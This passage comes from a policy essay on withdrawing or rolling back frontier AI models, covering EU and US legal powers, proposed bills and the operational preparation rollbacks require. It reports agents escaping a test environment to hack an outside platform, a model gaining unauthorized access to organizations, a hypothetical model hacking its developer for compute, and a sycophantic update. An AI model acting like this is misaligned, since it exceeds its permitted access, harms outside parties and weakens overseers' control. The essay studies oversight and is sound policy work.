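The standard for a withdrawal is vague. A request to reduce a risk must be based on an evaluation, but the article requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still be wise to evaluate the model first, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

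The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. This resembles FDA's reliance on voluntary recalls, except that the developer's promise can become binding. This process could have helped in the Fable 5 case if the Commission had published the agreed terms, since the full terms of Anthropic's commitments to the US government are not public.

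These powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The European Commission had announced in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical dialogues with developers would be its "first tool of choice" and that it might turn to its formal powers if the dialogues were not enough.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received them, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). When asked on September 11 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme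 cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

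In late November the Commission was still collecting information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow these requests for information with every available step, up to removing models from the market. As of early December, the Commission had not announced any withdrawal under Article 93.

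Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office will never act. Christoph compares its record with the Commission's under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after the rules took effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. That pace may be acceptable for a paperwork dispute but would be much too slow for a dangerous jailbreak.

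Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Act may also not cover the incidents under investigation. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin say this exemption covers the companies' tests. Even if the lawyers are wrong, ordering a model's withdrawal from the market would have no effect if the model has not been released, so the Commission would have to change how the company tests it.

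A withdrawal under the Act would apply only in the EU. The developer could block users located there and keep serving everyone else. Blocking by location is far easier than sorting users by nationality, which the June order required.

### What US law already allows

Export controls are the only power the US government has used to take a frontier model offline. They work quickly, but lawyers dispute whether they cover remote access to a hosted model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things they might cover. A control on the weights is the easiest to defend in law, but it would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. A control on dangerous outputs also has some legal basis, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack tool. A control on all foreign access to the model, which the Commerce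 Department imposed in June, is the hardest to justify.

Export controls would also do little about many faults. For example, they would not have given the government a sensible way to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the people at risk were ordinary users, many of them Americans.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has gone further than withdrawal and made companies delete models. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face recognition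 images and any algorithms developed from them, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

Most of these orders punished companies for how they had obtained or used personal data, which does not show whether a model is safe. The FTC can also act against harmful errors, as it did in the Rite Aid case, but its cases are slow. The Everalbum settlement came almost four years after the company introduced face recognition. Deletion is also permanent, so it is a bad remedy for a fault that the developer could repair.

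State laws give officials even less power to stop a model. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws. Besides the incident reports described earlier, they require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 lets the state seek financial penalties from a company that breaks its published commitments, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. Neither law creates a procedure for ordering a model offline. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have let the attorney general seek an injunction against a developer that broke the law.

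A state could still try to stop a model under its general laws, such as consumer protection laws. No state appears to have tested this against a frontier model, and a court might take a long time to decide.

### Two bills with different decision-makers

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

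The bill described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

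Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

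These rules would supply most of what was missing from the June order. Fable 5 was under export controls for 18 days, well within the time limit of a provisional order. It is less clear whether Amazon's findings would have met the standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

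The bill excludes the risk from publicly accessible information, but only if people can find that information outside a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore could not use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives out the same information. But another clause covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that assistance from a public chatbot is available to everyone. Anthropic's main defence in June, that weaker models could find the same weaknesses, would have tested this wording.

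The other proposal is a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft has similar thresholds for death and damage, and covers harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

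The table compares these proposals with the existing powers of FDA and the European Commission.

| | Who decides | What they must show | When a product has to stop | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA mandatory recall | FDA | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Immediately, when FDA orders distribution to stop | Hearing before FDA orders the recall |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed time; dialogue may come first | Dialogue; court review of fines |
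| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for 45 days | Immediately, if the danger is urgent | Fast hearing, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds | After the court agrees | In court, before an order |

The FRONTIER Act follows the FDA's approach, in which officials can stop a product first and hear from the company afterwards. Anthropic's draft would make the government prove its case before stopping a product. That protects a developer from a mistaken or political order, but it gives an attacker more time if the danger is real. Federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay could be short. But the judge would have to settle a technical dispute in that time without a staff of AI specialists.

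Both proposals also require much greater harm than FDA does before the government can order a withdrawal. FDA can order a recall of a device likely to kill one patient at a time. Neither proposal would let the government act against a chatbot that encouraged a few vulnerable users to harm themselves, even if the developer refused to fix it.

The word "imminent" could also cause trouble. In the hypothetical mass-harm case discussed earlier, withdrawal was justified even though an attack on any given day was very unlikely. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the jailbreak exists. But a court that read "imminent" in its ordinary sense might want evidence that someone was about to attack, and by then withdrawal might be too late.

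### Objections from safety advocates

Safety advocates strongly criticised Anthropic's draft. The main complaint in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) is that the draft would make a dangerous model very hard to block. The court would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in service.

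Calvin's point is fair, though the court would not ignore that harm altogether, because Commerce would first have to prove a catastrophic risk. The problem is more likely in a close case. A judge who has a detailed account of what customers would lose but only a disputed estimate of the danger may find it easier to refuse the order.

The draft also has weaker rules for evaluators than the FRONTIER Act, which would require them to obtain a license and show that they were independent of the industry. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under both proposals, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have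 72 hours to report it to Commerce. This requirement usefully links finding a fault to acting on it, but only if evaluators are willing to report a client.

Both proposals would override some state laws on frontier AI. Hashim says Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that blocking a model in court would probably become harder. The draft would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules as AI changed.

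Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the proposal's section on state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a spokesperson defended the proposal's "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Hashim also acknowledges that parts of the draft, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment, improve on the FRONTIER Act.

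The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about officials using the rules against it than about whether officials can enforce the rules against everyone. Anthropic had reason to worry after the June order. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the cabinet secretary who signed that order, and a developer could lose 45 days of sales based on a preliminary determination.

The bill might not prevent a similar order. It would be the only means for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter relied on the risk of foreign military-intelligence use. Commerce could argue that it can still impose export controls on those grounds. If Congress wants the bill's hearings and time limits to apply, it may need to specify whether Commerce can still use export controls to shut off a hosted model.

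### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In June, Amodei had called for a broader power than the one in his company's draft. Rozenshtein reports that the power he wanted would have covered any model found in outside assessments to present "unacceptable risks". "Unacceptable" could include dangers that are serious but not imminent.

In November Amodei published a further plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He does not support a general pause.

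The plan focuses on earlier decisions than a recall does. If it worked, the government would have fewer dangerous models to withdraw, and the inside evaluators might find faults that users cannot see. But stopping training does not take a released model offline, so the government would also need a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term usually means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford testing and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so strict rules could protect them from competition. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in what the law says, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out about the company's June proposals.

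The charge would be stronger if the rules applied to small competitors. The FRONTIER Act's most demanding requirement, continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator, applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A waiting period like Amodei's would also slow Anthropic down. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his September call for a slowdown. They may share his worries, but one would also expect their support if a slowdown benefited the companies already ahead.

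Sacks suspects that Anthropic wants rules that burden its rivals, while the safety advocates suspect that it wants rules too weak to restrain it. A company could want both, so Congress should judge each provision by its likely effect, not by who proposed it.

### Whether AI needs its own FDA

Some researchers have proposed a more ambitious system in which a regulator approves frontier models before release, much as FDA approves drugs. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended requiring developers to prove to a regulator that their models are safe, pass several approval stages, and keep supplying evidence after release. Industry fees would help pay for the regulator's work.

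Requiring approval before a developer can sell a model would shift the burden of proof to the developer. In a recall, the regulator generally has to show that a product is dangerous. Under an approval requirement, uncertainty about the danger would count against release. This could matter a lot for the worst risks, where neither side may be able to prove much.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell were more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They studied "approval regulation", in which a company needs a government license and must run certain experiments to get it. They identified four reasons why it might suit frontier AI badly:

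- It is hard to define the product that needs approval.
- Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate their chances.
- Risks can spread, for example when people copy or modify a model.
- Many different companies take part in building and using a model.

They still thought governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and that better tests might overcome some of these problems.

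Defining the product has become somewhat easier since then. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires a new public report when a developer substantially changes a model's deployment, for example by releasing its weights. Officials would still have to decide which updates count as substantial. FDA faces the same problem with medical software and deals with it partly through predetermined change control plans.

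Regulators also have more evidence about harm than they did in 2024, although they still can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The hack of Hugging Face showed that an AI agent can do damage outside its developer's systems. But it happened during testing, so a rule requiring approval only before public release would not have prevented it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Axios that regulators should instead assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. She also warned that developers would press for quick decisions if the checks came just before a launch. The FRONTIER Act would partly address the risk before release by letting the Secretary suspend a model's internal use.

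No regulator can recover copied weights, so the spread of risks remains a serious objection to withdrawal orders. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". But a regulator, unlike an individual company, can order the withdrawal of several hosted models with the same fault at once.

Calling for an "FDA for AI" can be misleading, because most people who do so have drug approval in mind, with large trials before sale, and FDA does not regulate most AI devices that way. An AI regulator modelled on 510(k) clearance and voluntary recalls would leave much of the responsibility with developers.

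It would also need many more specialists than FDA has been able to keep. GAO reports that FDA officials considered the agency's 2023 to 2027 workforce plan obsolete by early 2025, and that a hiring freeze then left recall posts empty. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism of the bill, which would put a new under secretary in charge of licensing evaluators and receiving incident reports. Congress could pass a well-designed procedure for emergency orders and still leave that office unable to judge, within a day or two, whether a reported jailbreak is as dangerous as claimed.

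## What must be in place before a model can be rolled back

An order to withdraw a model works only if the developer can carry it out. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for taking back all or part of a deployed frontier model. The paper, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapts the methods that security teams use to respond to computer break-ins. The plan covers only models whose developer, or another company in the supply chain, still controls access.

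### An early plan for corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five types. The last column gives a real case of each, most of them later than the plan.

| Type | What the developer does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks some users, or admits only approved ones | Mythos 5 returns for approved organizations, June 2026 |
| Frequency limits | Caps the number of requests, users or applications | Microsoft limits its Bing chatbot to 50 turns a day, February 2023 |
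| Feature restrictions | Filters answers, limits autonomy or shortens the text a model can process | Google turns off Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 |
| Use restrictions | Bars high-stakes uses or access to other tools | Google removes Gemma from a website where people asked it factual questions, 2025 |
| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts its power or destroys it | Anthropic takes Fable 5 offline, June 2026 |

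O'Brien and colleagues treat an earlier model as one of several fallbacks that customers can use during a restriction or shutdown, along with ordinary software and human staff. They do not treat rollback as a separate type of response. They divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of what a rollback needs has to be built during preparation, because building it takes weeks or months and an emergency may allow only hours.

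The voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023 included little of this. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) examined those commitments in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* and found gaps in monitoring and incident response after release.

Developers have since filled some of the gaps. Most of the safety policies that METR compared included conditions for halting deployment, and OpenAI has written an incident response plan. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. These measures mostly help companies notice and report problems. Developers have not made public how fast they could move users to an earlier model, or whether they ever practise doing so.

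### A record of which version served whom

A developer that doesn't know which version produced an answer can't tell how many people received faulty answers, whom to warn, or whether the complaints began with the latest update. It may also roll back the wrong component, since the cause can lie outside the weights, as it did in the Claude Code faults of 2026. A useful record therefore lists the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings used for each answer.

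Manufacturers identify each version of a medical device with a code on its label, the unique device identifier. *Unique Device Identification* (eCFR, 2013) requires a new identifier whenever a change results in a new version. If the manufacturer later brings back a discontinued version unchanged, it may reuse the old identifier, and the rollback then appears in the records as the return of a known product. Hospitals can also scan the code into a patient's electronic record, which makes it possible to find the patients affected by a particular version years later.

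Software often has no box to print a label on, so the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires standalone medical software to show its identifier on screen, for example each time it starts. If the software does not come in a package, the identifier must include the version number.

Under the device system, the manufacturer sets the limits within which two devices count as the same version, so it can decide that a small change in performance needs no new identifier. This weakness would matter more for AI, where developers have even more freedom. The April 2025 update that flattered users had the same name, GPT-4o, as the versions before and after it. Users could only tell which of the three had advised them by the date.

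If a developer records the time, account and model version for each conversation, it can count the people exposed to a version and write to them without keeping the conversations. It would need the text to find out who received a particular kind of bad advice, but some business customers forbid it to keep the text. Those customers could search their own files if every answer carried a version label. Similarly, in the December 2024 version of its guidance on planned changes to AI devices, FDA asks device makers how users will see version information when they review a device's results.

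### An earlier version that still works

The current version of that guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers the plans described earlier.

In the December 2024 version, FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original device and the most recent one. A comparison with the most recent one alone could miss a gradual decline. If a program loses one percentage point of sensitivity in each of five updates, every update may look acceptable next to its predecessor, but after the fifth the program misses five more cancers in every hundred than it did at clearance. AI developers who release an update every few weeks could miss a decline in the same way.

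FDA also recommends that the manufacturer promise not to release a change that fails its tests. It does not require a way to roll back a change that passes the tests and then causes problems in use. The last in a long series of example questions in the December 2024 guidance is whether there will be "criteria and/or a plan to roll-back an update", if applicable. The guidance is nonbinding, and FDA adds that some of the questions will not apply to every device.

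This omission is surprising because the system lets manufacturers change software without a fresh review. A manufacturer would still have to correct a dangerous update under the ordinary recall rules, but those rules do not guarantee that it has kept a working copy of the previous version. AI regulators who adopt change control plans should require them to include a way to restore the previous version.

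A developer can easily keep the old weights, which are just a large file. The developer also needs software that can still run the old model and safeguards that work against current attacks. A filter trained alongside the new model may perform poorly with the old one. Attackers will also have had months to share techniques that did not exist when the developer last tested the old model, so restoring it without checking could fix one jailbreak but introduce several others.

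The earlier model may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary model that hacks its developer's service to obtain more computing power. The developer shuts the model down and keeps earlier models offline until it knows whether they would do the same.

Fable 5's fallback is a milder, real example. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which is in constant use, so engineers would quickly notice if it stopped working. But Opus 4.8 was among the weaker models that matched Fable 5 when Anthropic repeated Amazon's demonstration. If the help the models gave there was dangerous, passing the request to Opus 4.8 would remove the danger only if the older model's safeguards blocked it. Anthropic maintains that the help was harmless, in which case the choice of fallback makes little difference.

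### Computing capacity for the fallback

A fallback also needs computers to run on. The specialised chips that run large models are expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to keep all of them in use. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when 60% of a company's traffic has to move to an older model within an hour.

The company receives 10 million requests an hour. Its new model answers 6 million of them, the fallback answers 2 million, and other models answer the rest. One server can answer 6,000 requests an hour with the new model or 10,000 with the fallback, which is smaller. The company keeps 20% more servers than it needs, to handle sudden peaks and repeated requests.

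| | Before the rollback | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour to the new model | 6 million | 0 |
| Requests an hour to the fallback | 2 million | 8 million |
| Servers running the new model | 1,200 | 0 |
| Servers running the fallback | 240 | 960 |

The fallback needs 720 more servers. If the company redirected all the traffic to the existing 240, those servers could answer at most 2.4 million of the 8 million requests, or 30%. The overload would also affect customers who were already using the older model without problems.

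The 1,200 servers running the new model are more than enough to make up the difference, but the company can't reuse them until their traffic has moved elsewhere. It can move the traffic in six steps, ten minutes apart. Each step moves 1 million requests an hour to 120 servers running the older model and frees 200 that were running the new one. If engineers can load the older model onto the freed servers within ten minutes, those servers are ready for the next step, and the company needs a reserve of only 120 servers for the first step. If loading takes twenty minutes, it needs 240, because the first two steps must both use the reserve.

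A larger fallback model would change these figures, and if it ran only on a different kind of chip, the company would need all 720 servers in reserve. A one-hour rollback is also ambitious, since OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. A company without enough servers in reserve can still limit how many requests each user makes, or serve hospitals and emergency services first if it can identify them among its customers.

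### Controls, resellers and notices

A developer that cannot restrict access for particular groups of users can only leave a model on for everyone or turn it off for everyone. Anthropic had to turn a model off for everyone in June 2026 because it could not sort its users by nationality. A developer can restrict access only by characteristics it has already recorded, so it must decide before an emergency which ones it will need. People who use a model through another company's app are particularly hard to sort, because the developer may know the company but not the app's users.

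O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing a list of customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, who would keep their access when others lose it. In another of their hypothetical cases, users of a leaked model learn to bypass a different company's filters. That company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. Developers therefore need to be able to shut a model down completely, even if they have such a list.

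Cloud resellers need the same controls. If a reseller runs its own copy of a model, its customers may unknowingly keep using the faulty version after the developer rolls back the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record where every copy runs and to contractually require partners with access to the weights to carry out corrections. The developer can check compliance by sending a test request through each reseller.

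The return of Fable 5 shows that resellers can follow a separate timetable. Anthropic announced that the model would be back in its own products on July 1, and that it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Such a delay costs money when a model is returning, but during a withdrawal it would leave people exposed to the fault.

Developers also have to tell customers about the change, or the customers' products may break for reasons they don't understand. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, and reaching individual subscribers by email and public announcement. They also recommend that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service make an exception for taking a dangerous model offline. Otherwise a developer could face penalties for every hour the model is offline, and might bring it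 back too soon.

A notice should cover past answers as well. In its letters, Philips told doctors how to find patients whose heart recordings had gaps. For change control plans, FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data on an updated model, and whether it will tell patients and users if the results differ in a way that matters. An AI developer could offer a similar service to a law firm that had used a faulty model to review thousands of contracts. Otherwise, the firm might learn that the model had changed but not realise that it should check its earlier work.

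### A person with authority to act

All these parts are useless if nobody dares to use them. In the imaginary case of the model that takes computing power, the trouble starts at one in the morning. An automatic limit soon closes the service to all but essential users, and by five the security staff have concluded that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team checks the written plan, finds that the situation justifies an emergency shutdown, and orders one without waking them.

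O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways to divide the authority to stop a model, but don't recommend one in particular. Toyota gave every worker on its production line a cord to stop the line, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Letting more people stop a model makes it less likely that a fault continues because the right manager is away, but more likely that someone stops the model over a false alarm.

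Automatic triggers involve the same trade-off. A filter has to act by itself, since a person cannot review a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. But a shutdown that triggers too easily would cause needless outages, and staff who receive constant false alarms stop taking them seriously. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for mild measures and high ones for shutdown. That fits the earlier calculation for the mass-harm jailbreak, in which officials could block biology questions on much weaker evidence than they needed to withdraw the model.

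The person in charge will also know that a withdrawal costs the company sales and may send customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues mention a possible remedy from shipping, where owners pool their largest risks in mutual insurance clubs. A similar fund could cover part of a developer's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict membership rules, because a company that expects others to pay for its withdrawals has less reason to test its models properly.

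### Why general-purpose models are hard to replace

Early withdrawals were easier. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours and Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days, before many other products depended on them. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when it went offline, but according to Al Carns, British hospitals and companies were already using it. Businesses now have software that can switch to a new model immediately, so they can come to depend on it almost as quickly.

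Companies that build products on a model write instructions that suit it, test their products with it, and sometimes train a customised version. An earlier model may not follow those instructions, or may format its answers in a way the product can't read. If it accepts less text at a time, long requests will fail. Customised versions are harder to roll back, because they contain the faulty weights and have no earlier counterpart unless the customer trained one.

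Many developers let business customers choose a dated version of a model and stay on it, which protects them from unexpected updates. Changing the default model will not move these customers, so the developer has to override their choice to roll them back. Customers who chose a fixed version to avoid surprises may be the least prepared for that change.

Agents create a different problem because they may be halfway through a task when the rollback begins. Suppose an agent has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the order. If the developer stops the agent, someone has to work out what it did. If another model takes over, it may pay again. Letting the agent finish avoids both problems but leaves the faulty model in control for longer. Developers can make this easier by having agents save their progress at points where another model or a person could safely continue.

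Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. A rollback restores the old weights but does not correct what the faulty model wrote down. If the faulty model wrongly recorded that a user wants to stop taking a medicine, the restored model may treat that as a fact. The developer therefore has to be able to find the notes a given version wrote and quarantine or delete them.

Hospitals and security teams need a substitute for the model that they have tried in advance. It can be an older model, conventional software or people, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on it by contract. People are a reliable fallback only if they keep practising the work. A hospital that has used AI to sort urgent scans for two years may no longer have enough staff on the night shift to do it by hand. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon,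 limiting the role of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback.

Individual users can also be attached to a particular model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Some users had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Developers also complained. Altman announced GPT-4o's return the following Tuesday (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*), and paying users kept access to it.

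In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than to earlier technology. He called it "a mistake" to suddenly remove models that users depended on for their work. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

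OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, on February 13, 2026, but users still protested. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live podcast with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. The notice gave people time to move their work, but it could not replace a companion. The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, and OpenAI kept the model available through its API at the time.

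These removals were commercial decisions, and OpenAI could reverse the first one because nobody had told it that GPT-4o was too dangerous to use. In a safety withdrawal, the developer might have to refuse similar appeals. Refusing is hardest when users like the fault itself. Some people enjoyed the agreeable manner that OpenAI tried to reduce in April 2025, and those who relied on it most may have been the most vulnerable to harm from it. Losing the model suddenly could harm them too, so the developer can prepare a careful explanation, preserve people's conversations and direct those in distress to help. It should not treat the number of protests as evidence that the model is safe.

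### From the alarm to the last request

The company in the capacity example can also estimate how long the faulty model will stay in use. These figures are invented too. Three of the steps start as soon as someone decides to act, so the total time is less than the sum of all the steps' durations.

| Step | Begins (minutes after alarm) | Ends (minutes after alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty opens the alarm | 0 | 10 |
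| Team confirms the fault | 10 | 40 |
| Named person decides on a rollback | 40 | 60 |
| Company moves users of its own service | 60 | 120 |
| Cloud resellers move their customers | 60 | 180 |
| Agents finish their tasks or stop | 60 | 240 |

The faulty model answers its last request four hours after the alarm. If the company moved its own users twice as fast, that time would not change, because agents would still be using the model. If it stopped every agent within 30 minutes of the decision, the time would fall to three hours, and the resellers would then be the slowest part.

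The time of the last request is a poor measure of harm if most users have already left. On the company's own service, the new model answers 6 million requests in the hour before the decision and another 2.5 million in the next hour, while traffic moves away in six steps. The total is 8.5 million, not counting resellers or agents. Halving the time to decide would avoid 3 million of these requests, while halving the time to move the traffic would avoid only 1.25 million and would require faster loading or more spare servers.

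Confirming the fault and reaching the right person may therefore deserve more attention than the technical switch. If the decision-maker were asleep and had no deputy, users could receive another 30 million answers from the faulty model during a five-hour wait. If the fault is a jailbreak, the last few users to lose access may matter more than the first few million, because an attacker will look for the reseller or agent that still has it. The company should set separate targets for when most users are safe and when all access ends.

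### Models used only inside a company

An unreleased model should be the easiest kind to roll back, because it has no paying customers or resellers and the company can identify all its users. But employees may rely on it heavily, as Anthropic's staff did in August 2026 with a model more capable than Mythos 5, and may give it access that no customer would get. It may write the company's software, run experiments or help train the next model.

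Turning off the model does not undo its work. If it added flawed code to a filter, that code stays there. The company needs a record of the model's changes so that people can review or reverse them. It also has to cancel the passwords and access keys the model's agents held, because a program an agent started can keep running after the agent has stopped.

The tools for rolling back a model should not depend on that model. If engineers use the model to read alarms, diagnose faults and operate servers, they may have no other quick way to do these jobs in an emergency. The company can test for this by switching the model off for a day and seeing which jobs stop. It loses a day's work, but it also learns which of the safety checks on the model rely on the model itself.

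Outsiders would probably not notice a fault in a company's internal model unless it affected someone else, as when an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. They also would not know if the company postponed a rollback because its own research depended on the model. The person with authority to roll back an internal model should therefore not be the head of the project that the rollback would delay.

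### When the weights are public

None of these preparations can retrieve an open-weight model. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team released the WizardLM-2 models and withdrew them within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which the company required before release. People had already downloaded the models, and copies soon appeared on other accounts. The licence for some of the models allowed anyone to redistribute them.

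Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had missed a test. It had not announced any particular danger, so the copies people had already downloaded may have done little harm. But if the test had later revealed a serious fault, Microsoft could not have removed it from those copies.

Google took a narrower measure when it removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models. In the autumn of 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google replied that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions, and ended access through the website. Developers could still use the model through a programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them. The removal probably protected the casual users most likely to believe the model's false claims, but it did not correct the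 model.

The closest comparison to an open-weight model is an implanted medical device, such as a recalled artificial hip that stays in the patient. But the number of faulty hips is fixed, while one copy of a model can become thousands. Patients also want to avoid harm, so they usually cooperate with a recall. Someone who uses an open-weight model to plan an attack wants to keep the dangerous version, and the people at risk are others who have never heard of the model.

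Websites that host models can delete the official copy and search for duplicates. This makes the model harder to find and may prevent many casual downloads, especially if the host acts in the first few hours. It will not stop a determined user, who can get the file from another site or directly from someone else. Removing the model can also deprive independent researchers of the copy they need to study the fault.

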